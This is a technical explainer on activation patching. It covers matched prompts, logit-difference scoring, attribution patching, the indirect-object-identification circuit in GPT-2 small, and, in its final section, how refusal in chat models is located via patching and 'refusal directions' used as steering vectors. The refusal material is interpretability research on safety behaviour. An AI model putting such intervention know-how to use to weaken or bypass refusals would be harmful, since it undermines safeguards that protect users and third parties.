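# Activation patching's need for matched prompts and a single score, and what to do when a behaviour offers neither

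## What activation patching measures, and the pair and score it requires

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network cause a particular behaviour. A researcher runs a language model on one text, saves some of the intermediate values it computes, then runs it on a second text and overwrites the corresponding values with the saved ones. If the output changes, the overwritten part is related to some difference between the two texts. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain models' behaviour by their internal computations. Researchers also call the technique causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis. Its usual form requires two nearly identical prompts and one number that scores the output. Researchers studying refusal, sycophancy, deception or the behaviour of long-running agents rarely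 have either.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Most current models are transformers, in which each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and a feed-forward block (an MLP), which works on each position separately. The layer adds their outputs to the residual stream. After the last layer, the vector at the last position determines the logits for the next token. An activation is any of these intermediate values, such as the output of one head at the fifth token.

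### Three runs, in two directions

Take "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt, the one that produces the behaviour under study (the answer "Paris"). The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which produces "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the experiment as three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
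2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved value from the clean run, let all later layers recompute, and record the output.

The researcher then repeats the third run for each component of interest, such as every attention head, and plots the results. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run is called denoising. In the reverse procedure, noising, the researcher saves the activations from the Colosseum run and copies them one at a time into the Eiffel Tower run.

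Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary. In denoising, everything except the patched activation comes from the Colosseum prompt, so if the model now answers "Paris", that activation was sufficient. In noising, everything else comes from the Eiffel Tower prompt, so if "Paris" disappears, the rest of the model could not produce it without that activation.

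Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use two toy circuits to show that denoising and noising results don't imply each other. In the first, a component C produces the answer only when A and B are both in their clean state. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the answer, because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone removes it. In the second, C needs only one of the two. Denoising A restores the answer, but noising A has no effect, because B is still clean. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The first circuit is a counterexample, because A carries relevant information but denoising it alone leaves the output unchanged.

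Real models contain either-or circuits. Some attention heads act as backups that do little until a researcher disables the head that normally does the job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so disabling the original head showed only about 30% of its real effect.

Positive results can also mislead. A component in layer 20 receives the output of layers 1 to 19, so copying in its clean activation also brings in the results of those layers' computation on the clean prompt. Denoising may make a single late component look sufficient even when half a dozen earlier ones did most of the computation.

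### The normalised effect

To compare patches, researchers put the result of each one on a common scale:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the score of one run. The usual score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and a denoising patch brings it to 1. The effect is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, so the patch closed 60% of the gap. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. Values can also fall outside this range. For example, a patch that pushed the score down to −3 would have an effect of −0.2, indicating a component that works against the clean answer. In noising, the same ratio is 1 when the patch does no damage and 0 when it switches the model completely to the corrupted behaviour. According to *Whose Effect Is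 It?* (2026), the logit difference and this normalisation are still standard practice.

Researchers also use this ratio to test a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim carries out the behaviour. They patch corrupted activations into everything outside the circuit and measure the share of the full model's score that remains, called the circuit's faithfulness. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) looked for circuits in GPT-2 small that kept at least 85% of the score with 1 to 2% of the model's 32,491 connections.

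### Why the two prompts must be close

A model does many things at once on almost any sentence. Given "The Colosseum is in", it registers that the text is English, that the sentence states a fact, that a place name should come next, and which landmark is in question. If a second prompt leads the model to do most of these things in the same way, the activations involved are nearly the same in both runs, so copying them from one run to the other changes almost nothing. Patching therefore isolates the part of the computation that depends on the difference between the prompts, and the researcher doesn't have to understand the rest.

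The corrupted prompt therefore determines what the experiment measures. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, says that it "essentially defines the task". Heimersheim and Nanda give three variations on the Colosseum sentence. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the components that handle the landmark. Using the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that represent the language of the prompt, and may leave recall of the fact unaffected. A pair in which one prompt ends in "the city of" and the other in "the country of" locates those that select which attribute of the landmark to recall.

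Because whatever the prompts share cancels out, patching misses it even when the behaviour depends on it. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that tell the two politicians apart, but misses any that establish that the answer should be a country. For this reason, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods in interpretability, describe matched prompts as a high-precision, low-recall intervention. They add that such pairs work best, and arguably only make sense, for binary contrasts. When a variable has many values or ordered ones, it is unclear what the second prompt should be.

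Unintended differences between the prompts confound the result. Suppose the corrupted prompt were "Which city has the famous Roman amphitheatre?" It differs from the Eiffel Tower prompt in landmark, grammar, length and punctuation, and each saved activation carries a mixture of all four. An effect of 0.6 would not show which of these differences caused it.

A researcher can avoid the second prompt by replacing an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset, or by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the key words. These interventions also remove information that has no bearing on the question, and they may push the model into states that no real text produces. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word swaps on factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found that the peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise. They do not claim that the noise results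 are illusory, but they suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. They recommend swaps wherever possible, and noise when the tokens do not line up or no analogous word exists.

### Why the score should be one continuous number

A patch changes thousands of logits at once, so ranking several hundred heads requires reducing each result to one number. That number should be continuous because most components contribute only partially. In the example above, the logit difference must rise from −2 to above 0 before "Paris" overtakes "Rome". If five heads each add 1 to the difference, no single patch flips the answer, and a score that records only right or wrong is zero for every head. If two of the heads are already patched, patching a third flips the answer, and that head appears responsible for the whole change.

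The logit difference also cancels whatever raises both answers equally, just as the matched pair cancels whatever the two prompts share. A head that adds 2 to the logit of every city name leaves the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" unchanged. Zhang and Nanda make this argument about a head that promotes all personal names, which matters to the model but isn't part of a circuit for choosing between two names. Log-probabilities would give the same difference, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from both. Logits also suit the architecture, because each component adds its output to the residual stream and so adds a roughly fixed amount to the difference. The effect on a probability depends much more on where it started, and the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise it by 1 percentage point or by 40.

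The logit difference can make a purely destructive patch look like a substantial partial restoration. Suppose, in the worked example, that a patch carries no information about Paris and damages the model so badly that all answers become equally likely. The logit difference is then 0, and the effect is (0 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.4. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this kind of false positive and advise checking the two logits separately, to see whether the patch raised the logit for "Paris" or only lowered the one for "Rome". They also suggest computing several scores, which takes little compute compared with running the model. When the scores disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

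They also advise starting with large units, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and patching heads or neurons in later sweeps. Path patching, which sends the replaced activation to only one chosen downstream component, should come after that. Prompts that differ narrowly suit the exploratory stage. To confirm a circuit, the researcher should instead vary everything the hypothesis mentions across a wide set of prompts, noise all the components outside the circuit, and check that the behaviour survives. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of prompts tested.

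### Five assumptions

The procedure works as described only if five things hold.

1. The prompts align token for token. Patching copies the activation at the fifth position of one run into the fifth position of the other, so an extra token early on puts every later position out of step. Alignment also depends on how a given model splits text. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, had to leave some measurements on a Gemma model blank because it breaks a two-digit number such as 42 into separate tokens, where the task required one.

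2. The prompts differ in one feature. Otherwise the effect belongs to a bundle of differences.

3. One known position decides the behaviour. The score comes from the logits at a single place, normally the end of the prompt. If the model might commit itself at the third word of its answer or in the third paragraph, the researcher does not know where to read.

4. Two known tokens stand for the behaviour and its alternative. "Paris" and "Rome" exhaust what matters in the landmark example. Many behaviours have countless wordings, and different behaviours can begin with the same word.

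5. The model reliably answers the two prompts differently. The gap between the clean and corrupted scores is the denominator of the effect, and when it is close to zero, small fluctuations look like large effects. Researchers usually discard the pairs that fail, which can leave very few. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), the test set had 5,600 rows, and the filter kept 89 pairs for which Llama 3.2 1B predicted both answers correctly.

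### Scoring longer answers and whole distributions

When an answer is longer than one token, researchers can keep the same procedure but compute the score with teacher forcing. They feed the model a fixed text, regardless of what it would have written itself, and read its prediction for the next token at each position. The score for the whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models that process images and text read values off bar charts, scored two complete numbers this way, subtracted one total from the other, and put the result into the same normalised ratio. This relaxes the fourth assumption but doesn't remove it, because researchers must still specify the two answers in advance. A high total also doesn't show that the model would have produced that text on its own.

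KL divergence doesn't require a pair of answers. It measures how far one probability distribution over next tokens, Q, is from another, P, by multiplying each token's probability under P by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P to that under Q, then summing the results. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In denoising, the patching effect is the amount by which a patch reduces the divergence from the clean run. The method applies to any prompt, and Heimersheim and Nanda consider it a good choice for comparing full outputs. But it counts every change, including ones of no interest, and doesn't show which answer the model moved toward. If the clean run answers "Paris", the divergence rises whether the model changes its answer to "France" or to "Rome".

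### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every pair, and the number of components grows quickly. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × gradient

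The gradient is the slope of the score with respect to the activation, taken in the run that receives the patch. If patching would raise a neuron's activation from 2 to 5 and the slope is 0.4, the estimated rise in the score is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Two forward runs give the activations, and one backward pass gives the slopes for all components. Kramár and colleagues use these estimates to rank the components, then patch the top-ranked ones to measure their effects exactly.

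The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, which it often does not. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways it can miss important components. The slope may be near zero at the current activation even though a large change to that activation would affect the score. A component's direct and indirect effects may also nearly cancel, so that a small error in estimating one is larger than their total.

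How much this matters varies widely. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found only a weak match between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27). Across fourteen combinations of model and task, Zhang and Wang found that the error on the five most important components ranged from about 7% to about 69% of the range of true effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation in one model that controls robots (r = 0.089). The errors may be concentrated in a few components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) traced 80% of the error on GPT-2 to four components.

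Integrated gradients, the usual refinement of attribution patching, averages the slope over several points between the two runs. For example, a component might raise the score one for one until its activation reaches 1, then have no further effect. If its activation is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, noising it lowers the score by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so attribution patching reports no effect. The slopes at 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average, 0.4, times the change of 3 gives 1.2, which is a fair approximation. Hanna and colleagues found five steps enough in practice, though they blend the input vectors of the two prompts, whereas this example blends the activation itself. Their version also makes KL divergence usable with gradients. Divergence from the clean run is at its minimum, zero, at the clean run itself, so its slope there is zero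 for every component and plain attribution patching reports no effect for any of them.

In Zhang and Wang's comparison, integrated gradients cut the error from 18% to 3% for GPT-2 on a name-completion task, but only from 69% to 64% for Pythia-410M on factual recall. They estimate that applying the method head by head to a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 25 days of GPU time per task. Their own correction, which adds an estimate of the curvature, needs less compute. On Llama-3.1-8B it also helped more with names than with facts, cutting the error from 20% to under 4% on names and from 53% to 49% on facts. All of these tests changed a single token, and Zhang and Wang leave changes of meaning that span several tokens to future work.

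## Indirect object identification: a task that fits the method

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", because John is the one giving. The recipient is the indirect object, so researchers call the task of completing such sentences indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied it in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random places, objects and single-token names. Across 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

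The simplest corrupted prompt changes one word, making "John" the answer: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". This pair meets all five assumptions of the standard recipe. The prompts match token for token and differ in one feature, which name occurs twice. The answer comes at one known position, after "to", and both candidates are single tokens. GPT-2 small also reliably ranks the correct name higher, doing so in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) used pairs of this kind on larger models too, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

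The corrupted sentence is also an IOI sentence, with the names' roles swapped. Its logit difference, still measured as "Mary" minus "John", should therefore average about −3.56.

The logit difference compares only the two names. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports its accuracy as about 80%, well below the 99.3% for the choice between the two names. The gap probably arises because other words, such as "the", can also follow "to".

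Other corrupted prompts test different things. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the answer and reverses the order of the first two names. "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to" repeats no name, so it has no single right answer. Wang and colleagues mostly used the second kind, with three random names.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They replaced each head's output in turn with its value from the three-name prompt, but let the change affect the logits only directly, not through later heads. For most heads this had little effect, but for three heads in layers 9 and 10 it greatly reduced the logit difference, and for two in layers 10 and 11 it greatly increased it. They then looked for the heads that determine where the first three attend, then the heads that feed into those, and so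 on towards the input.

The resulting circuit has 26 heads of seven types:

| Type of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous Token | Copies information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate Token | At the second "John", attends to the first and signals that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | Gives the same signal by a different route, attending from the second "John" to "went" |
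| S-Inhibition | At the final "to", attends to the second "John" and steers later heads away from that name |
| Name Mover | At the final "to", attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | Attends to names in the same way but lowers their logits |
| Backup Name Mover | Copies the answer if the Name Movers are disabled |

There are three Name Movers, two Negative Name Movers, four S-Inhibition Heads and eight Backup Name Movers. The other nine are Duplicate Token, Previous Token and Induction Heads. Together, the heads find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

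Wang and colleagues tested these roles separately. They computed what each Name Mover head would write if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also patched all four S-Inhibition heads at once, and the Name Movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

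The S-Inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first occurred. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes both signals even though the prompts differ by only one word, because the repeated name is now "Mary", which first occurs in a different position. Wang and colleagues needed further sets of prompts to separate the two signals, and found that position had the larger effect.

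Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design prompts that make the model fail. The circuit relies on detecting repetition, so they repeated both names. They inserted a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives something. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so added length alone did not cause the failures. They concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

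Wang and colleagues' account covers only attention heads. The model still performed well with any one MLP after the first disabled, but it could not do the task with all of them disabled. They left the MLPs' role to later work.

### Faithfulness and its limits

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences that follow the same template but use three different names. They didn't average over IOI sentences because those all repeat a name, so the average would still carry that information.

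They defined faithfulness as the distance |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference, M is the full model and C is the circuit. The distance was 0.46. The circuit therefore scored 3.10 of the model's 3.56, or 87%. Later papers usually report a ratio instead:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

Here "corrupted" is the score when every component has its corrupted activation. The ratio depends on which corrupted prompt is used. If the prompt uses three random names, neither "Mary" nor "John" has an advantage, so the corrupted score should be near 0 and the ratio is again about 0.87. If the prompt instead swaps the repeated name, the corrupted score is about −3.56, and a circuit scoring 3.10 would have a faithfulness of 6.66 / 7.12 = 0.94.

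The ratio becomes misleading when the model scores the two prompts almost the same. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, give an example from a multiple-choice marketing question. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored −0.04 on the original and −0.16 on the corrupted version, while the circuit scored 0.10. The ratio is 0.26 / 0.12, or more than 2, even though the circuit's score is 0.14 away from the model's score on the original, which is more than the 0.12 gap between the prompts. Their alternative divides the circuit's error by that gap, subtracts the result from 1, and replaces negative values with 0, so this circuit gets 0.

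Even on IOI, where the gap is wide, high faithfulness doesn't mean that the circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues built a cruder circuit without the backups and Negative Name Movers, and its score was only 0.1 from the full model's, closer than the fuller circuit's. They therefore added a harder test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to score alike after the same heads are removed from both. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole types of head. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left the two scores up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit can do most of the task, but it leaves out other ways the model can do it.

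Backup heads are one source of such gaps. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) show that backup heads can reverse the ranking of components. When they noised each group separately, the backups had an effect of 0.74 and the Name Movers only 0.14, although the Name Movers normally perform the task. They then repeated the test with the same prompts and score, but held sets of downstream components at their clean values so that those could not compensate. The effects became 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the Name Movers.

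### Changing the corruption or the score

Zhang and Nanda used the IOI circuit to compare experimental setups. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and scored the logit difference, they detected only one of the three Name Movers. When they changed the first two names instead, they detected all three with almost every variant of the method. They attribute this to each corruption tracing different information. Changing the first two names while keeping their positions highlights the heads that handle the names themselves.

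Adding Gaussian noise to the second "John", instead of swapping it, disrupts more than the information under study. On clean prompts the Name Movers give the correct name 0.58 of their attention. After a swap they attend just as selectively, but to the other name. After noise they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the clean S-Inhibition signal recovers the whole logit difference after a swap (an effect of 1.04) but only half after noise (0.49). Noise also makes one Duplicate Token head appear to hurt performance, although other evidence shows that it helps. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it supports their preference for swaps.

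The choice of score can matter just as much. Zhang and Nanda tested this on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with prompts like those about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. An earlier hypothesis held that the model retrieves such facts in the MLPs at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at every token, added up the effects across layers, and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens:

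| Corruption | Ratio when scoring probability | Ratio when scoring logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio above 1 means the last subject token has the larger total effect. With swaps, the last subject token looks more than four times as important as the middle tokens on one score and only about a fifth more important on the other. With noise, which total is larger depends on the score.

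Part of the reason may be the shape of the curve that turns logits into probabilities. If only two tokens are possible and their logit difference is d, the probability of the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Raising d from 0 to 2 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising d from 4 to 6 lifts it only from 0.982 to 0.998. A component that adds 2 to d therefore changes the probability more than 20 times as much in the first case as in the second.

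In denoising, the correct answer usually starts with a low probability, and there the curve exaggerates the strongest patches. Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of −4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.02. A patch that adds 2 raises the probability by 0.10, and a patch that adds 4 raises it by 0.48, so doubling the effect on the logits makes the effect on the probability almost five times as large. If patches at the last subject token are somewhat stronger than the others, scoring by probability will make them look much stronger. Zhang and Nanda's ratios also depend on how effects add up over layers, so this does not fully explain them.

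Probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. Swapping the second name in IOI leaves the original answer with an average probability of 0.03, so no patch can lower that average by more than 0.03. One of the two Negative Name Movers went undetected for this reason. With three random names, the starting probability is 0.0005, and both went undetected. The logit difference can keep falling, and it revealed both heads in each case.

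Another choice is how many layers to patch together. The factual-recall test patched five adjacent MLPs at a time. In a related test at the last subject token, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt with noise and scored the results by probability. The peak effect of patching layers together was 1.4 to 1.75 times the peak of their summed separate effects, depending on the number of layers. They recommend patching single layers first and treating a joint result as a property of the whole group.

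### Patches that activate an unused pathway

Patching can target part of a component. An activation is a list of numbers, and many researchers think that models represent features as directions in the space of these lists. To patch one direction, a researcher measures how far each run's activation extends along it, then replaces only that amount in one run with the amount from the other. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can produce the intended change in output through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

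Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit therefore does the copying. The first also holds x but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Patching the third unit from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along the diagonal between the first two units also gives an output of 5. The runs differ by 4 on the first unit, and the patch spreads this difference equally over both units, adding 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The change in output comes from the second unit, which is 0 on every real input. Replacing the first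 two units outright gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used pairs of IOI sentences that differ in the order of the first two names, and studied the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. Patching all of it raised the logit difference by 8%, slightly favouring the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues then used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's answer. Patching the single direction it found lowered the logit difference by 46.7%.

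That direction had a large component that cannot affect the MLP's output. The MLP converts 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed this component and patched the rest, the reduction shrank from 46.7% to 13.5%. The component differed between the two prompts and, as in the small network, the patch transferred that difference to a part that could affect the output.

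They think patching directions can still be useful. The same search in the residual stream after layer 8 found a direction that reduced the logit difference by 140.7% and reversed the model's preference in 74.8% of cases. Most of the effect survived a similar check, and further experiments supported the direction's role in carrying the position signal. They think a successful patch needs this kind of additional evidence before anyone concludes that the model uses the direction.

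Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see these results as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything, whereas their own searches on another task reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer on its own, and that three components that each close half the gap would together change it reliably. That seems right for a circuit with so many redundant heads.

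Wu and colleagues also claim that the test would reject the third unit of the small network, which does the copying. Removing the part of that unit's direction that cannot affect the output leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the usual formula for patching a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling it to that length gives 5. The misleading diagonal then also gives 5, because this network's output depends on only one direction, so the small network cannot show whether the test works.

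The GPT-2 result is stronger evidence, since patching the whole MLP and patching one direction in it had opposite effects. Both groups accept that the patch changes the output, which may be enough for a researcher who wants to control the model. A researcher who wants to know what happens on ordinary prompts also has to show that the direction carries the information when nobody intervenes.

### One dataset, several mechanisms

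Researchers usually average patching effects over a whole dataset and report one circuit for the task. Several papers from 2026 question whether a task has only one circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt that the model answered correctly, and the circuits clustered by prompt format. In "John and Mary ... John", the model can find the answer as the second item of a pair. In "Mary and John ... John", the answer comes first, and the model depends on more general cues about parallel structure. Both routes feed into the same later component.

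*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also found different circuits for different templates in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, on IOI and two other tasks. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them.

Other evidence suggests that some of this variation comes from noisy measurement. Wu and Barez used integrated gradients to find the circuit for one IOI prompt. That circuit failed to reproduce the model's behaviour on the prompt, but circuits found from paraphrases succeeded on it. If the paraphrases used a different mechanism, their circuits should have done worse. Wu and Barez attribute the failure to errors in scoring connections from a single prompt, which average out over a dataset. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's connections, circuits from single prompts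 recovered less than half of the score on average, while a circuit from the whole dataset recovered about 65%.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared circuits in models that rate text before and after rewording the instruction. In one case, 74.9% of the connections overlapped. For comparison, two circuits from different halves of the same data overlapped by only 65 to 70%, so in that case rewording made no more difference than drawing a new sample. Renaming the labels in the prompt as well gave overlaps as low as 39%.

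Noise is a less likely explanation for the subject-verb result, because it should also have made circuits within each group disagree. These results suggest that only some changes of wording alter the mechanism, and that researchers need a baseline from repeated samples to identify them.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show why faithfulness doesn't expose the problem. They mixed examples of two tasks in one dataset for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: addition, and remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on boxes, and the boxes circuit had 0.12 on addition, so neither explained the other task. A circuit from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the separate circuits on their own tasks. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both separate circuits,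 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the boxes circuit. A researcher who didn't know the dataset was mixed would see one faithful circuit.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks, using versions that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. They compared 136 pairs of versions across three models and four tasks. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. On IOI, only 3 of 21 pairs worked both ways. Each circuit came from 600 prompts, so errors from single prompts are less of a concern. They also allowed for noise in the test prompts, but not for how much each circuit would vary if it were found again with new data. Some versions were also harder, such as sentences with three people, so the figures don't measure the effect of paraphrase alone.

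Their remedy is to group prompts by estimated patching effects, then find one circuit per group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, since prompts with similar estimated effects may not share a mechanism.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, take the opposite approach and look for what paraphrases have in common. They average gradients over paraphrases and rank components by the patterns that remain, without corrupted prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, all ten top-ranked heads they checked were in the known circuit. But the method still needs a defined task and a way to score the answer, and they evaluated the rankings by patching in corrupted activations. Averaging also assumes that the paraphrases share a mechanism. If the model uses one mechanism for half the prompts and another for the rest, the average may hide the difference.

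With a matched pair of prompts and a logit difference, activation patching shows how replacing a particular activation changes the choice between two particular answers. It doesn't establish that the replacement acts through a pathway the model normally uses, or that the same components determine the choice when the sentence has a different form.

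## Refusal, scored on the first word of the answer

Chat models refuse some requests and answer others, so a harmful request and a harmless one look like a natural pair for activation patching. *Refusal mechanisms*, an early experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, used closely matched prompts. Each was "Tell me how to make a" followed by a harmful object, such as a bomb, or a harmless one, such as a pie, with 16 prompts of each kind. The score was the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure", and it cleanly separated the two sets.

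Refusal is the behaviour under study, so the harmful prompt is the clean one. Copying its residual stream into the harmless run restored the refusal score in three places. Two were unsurprising, because patching early layers at the object's position in effect replaces "pie" with "bomb", and patching late layers at the last position replaces the output. The third was in layers 5 to 15, at the start of the marker that closes the user's turn. With layer 9 patched there, the model still recognised that the request was about pies, but it refused to explain how to make one and described pies as harmful or illegal.

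The researchers traced much of this signal to six attention heads. Patching all six into a harmless run pushed the model towards refusal. Arditi, one of the researchers, later reported that the model still strongly refused a harmful prompt when the same heads were set to their harmless values. The heads are therefore sufficient for refusal but not necessary, as in an either-or circuit.

Even these prompts don't fully align, because the objects vary in length. The researchers padded the shorter prompts on the left so that the last token of each object fell at the same position. Adewuyi, in *a replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'*, had trouble interpreting the results until he kept only single-token objects.

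Most harmful requests have no closely matched harmless prompt. A request for a forged bank letter and a request for a banana bread recipe differ in topic, wording and length, so the fifth token of one has no counterpart in the other. Only the closing tokens line up, because the chat template adds the same ones after every request. Researchers can patch activations at those tokens, but each activation carries every difference between the two requests.

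### Harmfulness and refusal change together

Averaging over many prompts removes some of these differences. Arditi and colleagues (2024) first looked for a refusal circuit with activation patching, path patching and attribution patching, then turned to a simpler measurement:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

If topic and length vary the same way in both sets, their contributions to the two averages roughly cancel. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they added it to the residual stream on harmless requests, the models refused. Researchers call a vector used this way a steering vector.

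The two sets of requests were chosen to differ in harmfulness, so averaging doesn't cancel that difference. The direction could represent the decision to refuse, the model's assessment of the request, or both. The same ambiguity applies to any component found by patching between harmful and harmless requests.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used a model's mistakes to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. They collected harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, then checked which group of correctly handled requests their activations resembled. At the last token of the request, accepted harmful requests resembled refused harmful ones, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the last token of the template, they resembled accepted harmless ones, so the activations grouped by refusal. Refused harmless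 requests resembled accepted harmless ones at the first position and refused harmful ones at the second. These results held in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, though in Llama 2 the refusal grouping appeared only in later layers.

They then computed a direction at each position, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Adding either to harmless requests could produce refusals, so a refusal score alone could not distinguish them. To separate the two, they appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. For a harmless request like "how to kill the lights in my room?", the right answer is "No", which is also a typical refusal word. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". If the refusal direction had also made the model see the request as harmful, that answer should have changed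 too.

How well refusal and harmfulness can be separated depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, computed a direction for each from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in layers 20 to 28, and the overall pattern recurred in five model families. It is therefore hard to tell whether a patching effect in the middle layers comes from refusal or from harmfulness. The two may be easier to tell apart in late layers, but whether the model will refuse may already be settled by then.

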